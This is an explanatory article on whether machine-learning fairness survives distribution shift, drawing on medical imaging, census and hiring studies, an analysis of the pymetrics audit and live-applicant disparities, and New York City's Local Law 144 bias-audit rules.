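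| Source of bias | Example | Matching group metric | When the best fair predictor is also the most accurate one in the unbiased population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record crimes by one group more often | Demographic parity | No simple condition |
| Selection on the outcome | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have lab tests, and the data cover only people with tests | Equalized odds | If the outcome is equally common overall in both populations |
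| Selection on features | A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group | Calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction are equally likely to have the outcome in each group | Always, under the paper's assumptions |

One test used census income data with an invented protected attribute. On data with measurement error, a counterfactually fair predictor was 77.0% accurate, compared with 82.8% for one that used the attribute. On unbiased data, the fair predictor was more accurate, at 82.0% compared with 80.3%. Selection on the outcome produced a smaller reversal, with the fair predictor behind by 1.6 percentage points on the biased data (86.1% to 87.7%) and ahead by 0.9 on the unbiased data (86.6% to 85.7%). With selection on features, the two predictors were almost equally accurate in both populations. A developer who compared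 them only on biased data would have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by using the fair predictor.

The theory relies on a strong assumption, which Anthis and Veitch call a purely spurious association and name as a limit of their work. Once we know a person's attribute, the features it affects must add no information about the outcome. The law school data probably violate this assumption, because an entrance score that race has lowered may still help predict first-year grades.

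They also describe each group metric in the table as equivalent to counterfactual fairness. But passing the matching metric doesn't show that a predictor is counterfactually fair, just as satisfying demographic parity didn't show it in the admissions example. Veitch and colleagues explain that a group metric describes averages, while counterfactual fairness must hold for each person.

Veitch and colleagues have a weaker result, which needs fewer assumptions, for cases where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. If only the link between attribute and outcome changes, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the old population is also the most accurate fair one in the new population, though an unfair one might be more accurate. Such a predictor satisfies equalized odds, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) shows that the overall distribution of its predictions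 then depends only on how common the outcome is. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) also connects equalized odds to stability when each group's share of the qualified and unqualified people changes. For example, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, the hiring model classifies 80% of applicants correctly however the qualified ones are divided between the groups, although its impact ratio still changes with the base rates.

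If the police start recording more of one group's crimes, that group's recorded base rate rises, but the selection rates of a model already in use stay the same. This effect of measurement error is consistent with the impossibility theorem, though it seems to contradict it, because only the records of who offended have changed, not the people or their features. This is a concept shift, and it breaks Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, since the people now recorded as non-offenders differ from those recorded that way before. An auditor who sees a base rate change should therefore find out whether the people or the recording of outcomes changed. The audit's impact ratio may be out of date if the people changed, and its error rates may be if the recording did.

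## Evidence from hospitals, census data and hiring

Most of the theorems in the previous section allow only one thing about a population to change at a time. When a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere, its patients may differ from those the model was built on in age, illness and how staff photograph or record them, all at once. Researchers have studied the effect of such changes by measuring a model's fairness in one population and then in another.

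### Medical models in new clinics

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs, using cases from a US teledermatology service with 17 sites in two states. They counted the model as right if the correct condition was among its top three guesses. On new cases from the same service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it differed by up to 12.86 points between age groups.

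To find out what had changed, they first compared age and sex, then the mix of conditions among patients of the same age and sex, and finally the images of patients who also had the same condition. All three differed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40, and the frequency of three conditions differed significantly. Their files could also contain more photographs. The data met none of the assumptions that would have guaranteed that fairness would transfer.

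Their second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units, so an auditor who compared only that figure would have seen no change. But compared with other patients, those aged 45 to 64 got less accurate predictions in the general units and more accurate ones in the cardiac units.

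Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units, but it rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, where the equalized odds gap also rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The reversal for patients aged 45 to 64 may explain this, because a correction that helps a group where it is behind will widen the gap where it is already ahead.

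### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used six methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models were trained to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to identify normal X-rays. The researchers defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often a model missed illness.

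On the Boston data, ordinary models had large gaps between groups. For enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several training methods nearly closed this gap with little loss of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. They computed the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and protected attribute. It was negative in five, positive but below 0.5 in three, and higher in the other eight. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, it was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Accuracy, by contrast, transferred well in every combination.

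A high correlation does not mean that the gaps stayed small, because the correlation would still be perfect if every model's gap doubled at the new hospitals. The results for race come from only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, because the other four did not record patients' race.

One model in the study moved in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston the error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them. The gap alone doesn't show that the model got worse for both groups, so an auditor should also report each group's error rate.

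One cause may be a decision threshold that no longer suits the new images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models tested on another hospital's X-rays typically still caught most illness but flagged many more healthy patients. The study did not compare demographic groups, but such a change may not affect every group equally.

### Which models kept their fairness

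A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The best training method on average was DANN, which trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the model's features and penalises the model when the predictions are correct.

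The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons. A rank test comparing 42 results with 42 others cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the calculation probably counted 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate observations. The advantage may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Later experiments also show that the advice has limits. Parikh and colleagues compared two ways of removing demographic information from a model's features. The first makes the features similar across groups overall, while the second makes them similar only among people with the same outcome, so that sick women resemble sick men and healthy women resemble healthy men. The table shows their results for detecting fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, after they removed half of the women with the condition from the data. In the first two columns of figures,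 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Detecting the condition | Recovering sex from the features | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Alike overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Alike within each outcome | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Both methods reduced the equalized odds gap, but neither removed all information about sex. On a Dutch tabular dataset, the first method came much closer to removing all of it, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the model became much worse at its task. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods removed only part of the demographic information. DANN's success in Yang's experiment may have the same explanation.

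Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, tested when removal helps by adding known biases to medical images. For one group, they dropped cases, corrupted the images or changed the labels. In 660 runs, they trained models on the biased data and then tested them on unbiased data. Removal raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy only when the images were corrupted and the model could easily tell the groups apart. It brought little benefit with the other two biases, and it lowered accuracy for both groups when they were hard to tell apart.

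They also prove that removing demographic information cannot improve accuracy when the model's future patients resemble its training data, because information that helped prediction in training will help equally in use. Removal can improve accuracy only if the information is misleading and the misleading pattern will disappear.

These findings are compatible with Yang's. Jones and colleagues saw gains when models encoded a lot of demographic information, as the Boston models did. The two studies also measured different things. Yang and colleagues ranked models by the gap between groups, which can shrink because the better-served group does worse, while Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy. A developer can sensibly prefer a model that encodes less demographic information, but only after checking that no group's accuracy has dropped.

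### Adding patients from other hospitals

Another common remedy is to train on more varied data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group at the first hospital.

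At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, adding data improved accuracy for White patients but sometimes lowered it for Black patients. Choosing the source hospital with the largest share of patients from a group did not reliably help that group. Neither did choosing the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients most resembled those at the first hospital.

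Some of this variation is noise. Each test set had 400 patients, so a group that makes up 5% of them has only 20, and one misclassified patient lowers the group's accuracy by five points.

The best predictor of accuracy for a group was how closely its share of positive predictions matched its share of actual positives. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because every surplus positive prediction is an error, but hospitals can still check the match easily. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining added data with recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed rates.

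Adjusting a model with data from the new population can narrow the gap between groups. *FairTune* (2025) further trained models that estimate heart rate from light-based pulse sensors on new datasets. Correcting for bias during this training cut the gap from 2.36 beats per minute to about 0.7 in one transfer, but left a gap of about 7 in another.

Few developers of medical models collect the evidence needed to notice a problem. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that classify ultrasound images. Only 27 tested the model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None had set a maximum acceptable gap in advance.

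### Census data across states and years

Much of the early research on fairness methods used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 US survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset and showed that the threshold distorts the results. In the 1994 data, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for nearly everyone in these groups is usually right. An ordinary model was 85% accurate overall, but 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women. With a threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy noticeably more than it did at $50,000.

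"Retiring Adult: New Datasets for Fair Machine Learning" replaced the Adult dataset with larger datasets from the American Community Survey, covering every state and the years 2014 to 2018. The new tasks include predicting income, employment, health coverage and commuting time.

When Ding and colleagues trained an income model on one state and tested it on the others, the gap in selection rates between racial groups could grow or shrink. Setting a separate pass mark for each group to achieve demographic parity in the first state did not prevent this. Time had much less effect than location. When they trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the gap in selection rates barely changed. Models adjusted to achieve parity in 2014 remained close to it.

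Ding and colleagues leave open why fairness was more stable over time than between states. A likely reason is that the features of a national population change little in four years, while states differ more in jobs and education. Rising wages would cause a concept shift, which lowers accuracy but leaves selection rates unchanged.

A stable gap can still be large. In the 2018 data, the uncorrected national model predicted a high income for White people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. Between the 1994 and 2018 datasets, the true positive rate rose for both groups, but the gap between them widened from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points.

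The results also depend on whether a developer applies the correction nationally or state by state. Training and correcting one model for the whole country gave 79.2% accuracy and a gap of 0.3 points. Training and correcting a separate model for each state gave 80.2% accuracy and a gap of 0.6 points in the other direction.

Later work on the same survey changed the prediction task instead of the population. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested methods that remove group information from data so that other developers can use the result for their own predictions. Researchers had usually checked such methods only on the outcome used in training. The methods did much worse on outcomes only weakly related to that one. In a health dataset, data processed for fairness sometimes led to larger demographic parity gaps than the original data.

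### When fairness transferred

Parikh and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which only the base rates changed. They trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data from which they had removed up to 75% of one group's positive cases. For the model whose features were similar across groups within each outcome, the equalized odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. For the model whose features were similar across groups overall, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Asiaee and Aryan's theorems predict this pattern.

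Fairness transferred in this test and in Ding's comparison of years because the metric did not depend on what had changed. In the dermatology and intensive-care studies, too much changed to rely on either equalized odds or demographic parity.

That explanation does not account for Yang's result for fluid around the lungs. Every kind of shift Yang and colleagues measured was present between the hospitals, yet the models that were fairest across age groups in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. The large age gaps in Boston, which reached 30 points, may have helped preserve the ranking. A ranking is more likely to hold at other hospitals when models differ by that much than when they differ by a point or two.

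Images that look very different are a harder case. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, collected 100,000 faces from photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and had models predict whether each person was elderly. When the training and test data both included all four styles, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the method. When the researchers tested models on a style left out of training, the gap was at least 0.125. They used different methods in the two experiments, so the difference between these results doesn't measure how much fairness was lost. The relation between age and gender also varies between styles, which would change the gap even for a model that made no mistakes.

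### Biased labels in hiring data

All the error rates above treat the recorded outcome as correct. Hiring data often record only what an employer decided, and if employers discriminated, an auditor who uses those decisions as the right answers will count a model as correct when it repeats the discrimination.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a field experiment on age discrimination, in which economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable across ages, yet employers called back 19% of applicants around 30 and 14% of those around 50 or 65.

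If a model learns from these callbacks, an auditor who checks its false positive rate will make two kinds of error that hide a preference for younger applicants. The false positive rate is the share of applicants without a callback whom the model selects. Some older applicants deserved a callback but did not get one, so the auditor counts selecting them as a mistake in their favour. The auditor also counts it as a correct decision when the model selects younger applicants who got a callback only because of their age.

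Sariola and colleagues give an invented example with 100 rejected applicants in each group. The correction changes the labels of 20 applicants in each group, and the model had selected 15 of those 20.

| | Applicants who should not get a callback | Selected by the model | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, employers' labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, employers' labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
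| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The model's decisions are the same throughout, but the gap grows from 10 points to 31.

In the real data, they first applied a standard remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. To test it, they made a repaired set of labels. They estimated how much being younger would change each applicant's chance of a callback, then used these estimates to choose which younger applicants should lose a callback and which older ones should gain one, until the rates matched.

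The table shows the results of the standard remedy. Each figure is the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, so a positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

| Data and model | Employers' labels | Repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, random forest | −0.031 | +0.042 |
| Discrimination doubled, random forest | −0.038 | +0.133 |
| 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants speak Spanish, random forest | −0.08 | +0.145 |
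| The same, neural network | −0.11 | +0.27 |

Every model seems to favour older applicants slightly when evaluated on the employers' labels, but favours younger applicants when evaluated on the repaired labels. A neural network trained on the original data had a gap of 0.095 on the repaired labels, the disparity of roughly 10 points that the paper highlights. Training the random forest on repaired labels, as well as evaluating it on them, reduced its gap from 0.042 to 0.017.

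The Spanish example resembles ordinary hiring data, where groups differ in useful skills. Employers prefer applicants who speak Spanish, so a model that learns this preference selects younger applicants more often.

The exact figures are less certain than the mechanism. Matching the callback rates requires changing about 408 labels in each group, some 2% of the total. Even if the model had selected all of those applicants, the gap would change by at most 0.055, less than the 0.073 in the table's first row, so something else must also have differed between the two evaluations. The procedure as printed also gives callbacks to the older applicants who would have benefited least from being younger, although the stated aim is to help those who lost the job because of their age. The models predict callbacks only slightly better than chance, so a model trained on more informative résumés could behave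 differently.

Sariola and colleagues could decide how many labels to repair because the experiment made the two age groups comparable. An employer with ordinary records doesn't know what the callback rates would have been without discrimination. Selection rates and matched-pair tests avoid this problem because they don't use outcome labels.

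## A hiring tool that passed its audit

Selection rates describe only the people in the test, even when they are calculated correctly. Pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software, said it checked the selection rates of every model before release, and outside researchers confirmed in 2020 that its software did this correctly. A 2026 study of 4.2 million applications to Pymetrics's clients found many positions where the models recommended Black or Asian applicants far less often than others.

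### The test before release

Applicants to a pymetrics client play at least twelve short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. A model then scores how closely each applicant's play resembles that of people who already do the job well. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the three sets of players behind each model:

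- **In group.** Typically 50 to 100 of the client's own high-performing employees in that job.
- **Out group.** A sample from the pymetrics database, standing in for the people who might apply.
- **Bias group.** Typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex, with equal shares from each group.

Pymetrics trained the model to tell the in group from the out group, then ran it on the bias group. Scores fell into three tiers, usually divided at the 50th and 70th percentiles. The impact ratio had to be at least 0.8 at both cut-offs. If no model was both accurate and fair enough, staff could drop the model or ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples.

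Equal shares made the test more precise. A random sample of 10,000 players might include only a few hundred from a small racial group, whereas a sample split equally among five racial categories includes about 2,000 from each.

### What the auditors checked

Wilson and colleagues, computer scientists at Northeastern University, audited this process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university before seeing the results, and the researchers kept the right to publish their findings. They read the source code and the records of seven completed client projects.

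The code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial categories, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors also supplied manipulated employee data, as a dishonest client might. This could make the search for a fair model fail, but the auditors were unable to get a biased model past the check. The software allowed employees to upload untested models, so pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent it.

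The way pymetrics handled missing data was a possible flaw. Some groups had more missing game results than others, and the company replaced missing values with the median across all players. The auditors tried other methods on one model and found little difference. The model stayed above 0.8 at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

They concluded that pymetrics had passed. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the audit much more thorough than one of HireVue, another hiring-software company. But it noted that the pymetrics audit gave no bias statistics for finished models. Clients therefore knew that a standard model had scored at least 0.8 on the bias group, but not whether it had scored 0.81 or 0.98.

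The audit left out several things:

- **Yearly checks on live applicants.** Pymetrics said that it retested released models on the people who had actually applied, and replaced any that failed.
- **Customised models.** Clients could have pymetrics add or remove game traits, change which groups it compared, or replace the four-fifths rule with another standard.
- **Combinations of race and sex**, such as Black women.
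- **The games themselves**, including whether they predict job performance.
- **The choice of standard.** The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule.
- **Other periods.** The findings cover only the process in use in summer 2020.

The yearly checks mattered mainly because the auditors had doubts about the bias group. It included only people who had applied for jobs with earlier clients and answered an optional survey, and applicants for a new client's job might differ from them. Wilson and colleagues considered the checks a reasonable safeguard, but they had not examined whether pymetrics carried them out properly.

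### The results for live applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings. The researchers counted an applicant as recommended if the model's score was above 0.5, which was true of 58% of applications.

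They first pooled all the applications, then examined each position separately. A position showed adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions assessed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
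| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled data, but 82 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of the group's total, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Forty-seven positions had an adverse impact on Asian applicants. Those positions received 115,317 applications from Asian applicants, or 14.74% of the group's total, and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one.

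Bommasani and colleagues also calculated how many more applications the models would have recommended in these positions if each group had matched the rate of the most recommended group. The shortfall was 11,513 applications for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants. Dividing by the number of applications gives an average gap of 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants, so these positions were more than slightly below the threshold.

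The share of applications is larger than the share of positions partly because a gap is more likely to be statistically significant when many people apply. The 82 positions averaged 488 applications from Black applicants, while the other positions assessed averaged at most 166.

### How certain the figures are

The researchers tested hundreds of positions, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction with a limit of 5%. At that limit, they would expect at most about four of the 82 positions to be false alarms. They note that the uncorrected count may matter too, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

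Even after the correction, gaps tend to look larger and more significant than they are, because each group's rate is compared with the highest rate in that position, and the highest of several rates is often high partly by luck. But the same problem affects the Hispanic results, and about as many Hispanic people applied as Black people. Only 0.8% of positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants after correction, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the 10.6% for Black applicants.

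Missing data on race is a bigger limitation. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups. The researchers assessed only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants. They expect their totals are too low because they could not count adverse impact in the remaining positions. The percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race play the games differently from those who don't.

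The missing data may also have limited the yearly checks. Pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but only 40% of applicants in the 2026 study had reported their race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information. Where an employer refused, the company may have had no way to check the model's effect on racial groups among live applicants.

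Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on them, compared with 35% for Black men. The 2020 audit had excluded combinations of race and sex.

These figures do not show that any model was illegal, because Bommasani and colleagues could not measure whether the games predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also had no data on whom the employers hired, although they think employers very probably rejected most applicants the models did not recommend.

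### How pooling hid the disparities

Researchers at pymetrics had published selection rates for many groups and found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. According to Bommasani and colleagues, that analysis pooled applications across all positions and employers. Pooling can hide a disparity, as an invented example shows.

| | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
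|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 500 | 350 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Position 2 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 100 | 35 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 200 | 105 (52.5%) | 0.88 |

The pooled ratio passes because the equal rates in Position 1 dilute the gap in Position 2. It also depends on how each group's applicants are divided between the positions. If 160 of the 200 Black applicants had applied for Position 1, their pooled rate would be 63%, higher than the White rate, even though the ratio in Position 2 would still be 0.70. At Berkeley, pooling instead produced a gap between men and women that did not appear within individual departments.

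Something similar probably happened in the pymetrics data. The shortfall in the 82 positions alone equals 7.45% of all applications by Black applicants, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and White applicants. Either Black applicants did relatively well in some other positions, or they applied more often where the models recommended most people. The comparison is approximate because White applicants were not always the most recommended group in a position.

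Sorting positions by occupation revealed little more. Only architecture and engineering had average impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, yet 16.7% of the positions showed adverse impact on them after correction.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so the analysis by position is more relevant to an employer. Pymetrics knew this, and *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes the company's instructions to test each combination of position and location separately.

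### Why approved models may have failed

Although pooling explains why the company's published figures looked fair, it does not explain why individual models passed a test on the bias group and then failed with live applicants. The 2026 study does not isolate the cause, but the two studies together suggest several possibilities.

**The applicants may have differed from the bias group.** This would be a distribution shift, and it is the explanation the 2020 auditors' doubts point to. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and half of the higher-scoring group passes. If the other group's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower in the bias group, the impact ratio is 0.92. If it is 0.4 standard deviations lower among applicants for a particular job, the ratio is 0.69.

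The overall recommendation rate is weak evidence of such a shift. Bommasani and colleagues at one point describe the scores as percentiles. If 0.5 was the median score of a reference group of players, half of that group would pass, but 58% of live applications did. But elsewhere they describe the scores as probabilities, in which case there would be no reason to expect a 50% pass rate.

**The cut-offs may have differed.** A stricter cut-off usually lowers the impact ratio. With the same kind of normal distributions, for example, the ratio falls from 0.80 when 30% of the higher-scoring group passes to 0.77 when 20% does. Some clients divided applicants into five tiers, so an employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a lower ratio than in the pre-release test. But the 2026 study used a lenient cut-off for every position, so stricter cut-offs chosen by employers cannot explain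 its results.

**Clients may have changed the model or the test.** One of the seven projects the auditors examined had extensive changes to its fairness test, but Pymetrics had included it for that reason, so it is weak evidence of how common such changes were. The 2026 data also include models from before and after the 2020 audit, when the process may have been different.

**Some models may have passed partly by luck.** Pymetrics used the bias group both to search for a fair model and to approve it, which favours models that happen to do well on those players. With about 2,000 players in each racial category, the impact ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. A model with a true ratio of 0.76 could therefore pass by luck, but luck could not hide gaps of 25 to 29 points.

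A shift in the applicants seems the most likely explanation for many of the large gaps, but this is an inference. Pymetrics could test this by running each failed model on its original bias group and on the live applicants, with the same cut-off. If a model passed only on the bias group, the difference between the two groups would be the cause. If it failed on both, the approval process would be at fault. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

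Such a rerun is feasible. For another part of the 2026 study, pymetrics ran 495 models on a sample of 1,000 past applicants to test whether the models tended to reject the same people. Every applicant with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But people apply to only a few positions in practice, and 10% of those who applied to four were rejected by all four. If the decisions were independent and each position rejected 42% of its applicants, the average, the figure would be 3%. One reason for the gap is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. An audit of one model at a time cannot detect these repeated rejections.

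### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have it independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The city's rule, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, requires the audit to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, so it covers groups that the pymetrics audit left out.

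But *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* of the Rules of the City of New York allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

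In the city's example, a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. The tool has selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The summary does not show whether every employer had a ratio near 0.84 or some had 1.0 and others 0.6.

The pooled pymetrics data would look even better in such an audit. In the 2026 study, the lowest ratio for any combination of race and sex would be 0.89, for Asian women. An employer with one of the 82 positions could publish those figures and meet the law's calculation requirements, provided it had contributed its data.

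A good reason to allow some pooling is that it helps an auditor detect a bias present across many employers. Another of the city's examples has only 28 Hispanic applicants, 64% of whom get high scores, and 32 Black applicants, 50% of whom do. The impact ratio is 0.78, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. An audit could report the pooled result alongside separate results for each position with enough applicants, as Bommasani and colleagues' first recommendation would require.

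According to DCWP, the law also "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit, but in *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, applicants are suing a vendor over its screening tools. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the age discrimination claims, a category Local Law 144 audits do not cover, to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

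Enforcement has been weak. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an employer without an audit may be breaking the law or may believe the law does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite *Null Compliance* (2024) on this problem.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their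 use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale says it expects the department to enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish audits, but those audits would not have to show results for individual positions unless the city also changed its rules on pooling.

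## Estimating fairness for the deployment population

Pymetrics approved its models using one set of players and then applied them to another. An auditor who knows something about the people a model will assess can often estimate its fairness for them before release. The auditor may have a full set of the new applicants' files, a forecast of their age mix, or only a guess at how much they will differ from the people used to test the model.

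### Files without outcomes

Suppose an employer has last month's applications from a new city but doesn't know which applicants would do the job well. These data are unlabelled, meaning they lack the outcome Y. An auditor can still measure selection rates by running the model on the applications and counting the applicants it selects. The auditor can also run a matched-pair test by swapping the names on the same applications. Neither calculation needs an assumption about how the new applicants differ from the old ones.

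Error rates do need outcomes, which the auditor has only for the test cases. Reweighting makes the test cases resemble the new population by giving each one a weight:

weight = share of the new population with these features / share of the test data with these features

Take the model from an earlier section that selects 90% of qualified applicants with conventional careers and 50% of qualified career changers. Conventional careers make up 75% of the test data but only 25% of the new files. We assume that both kinds of applicant are equally likely to be qualified, so the mix among qualified applicants is the same as the mix in the files. The weights are 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 for conventional careers and 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 for career changers, and the estimated true positive rate (TPR) is

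0.75 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6

Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.8.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few cases count for a lot. The usual measure of this loss is

effective number of cases = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For 1,000 qualified test cases, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (750 × 1/9 + 250 × 9), or about 429. The 95% margin of error is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for 1,000 cases drawn from the new population.

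Real files have too many features for an auditor to count every combination, so a common solution is to train a second model to distinguish the test cases from the new files. If the model is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a test case a 75% chance of being a new file, that case gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The auditor should do this separately for each protected group, since the mix may have changed in only one of them.

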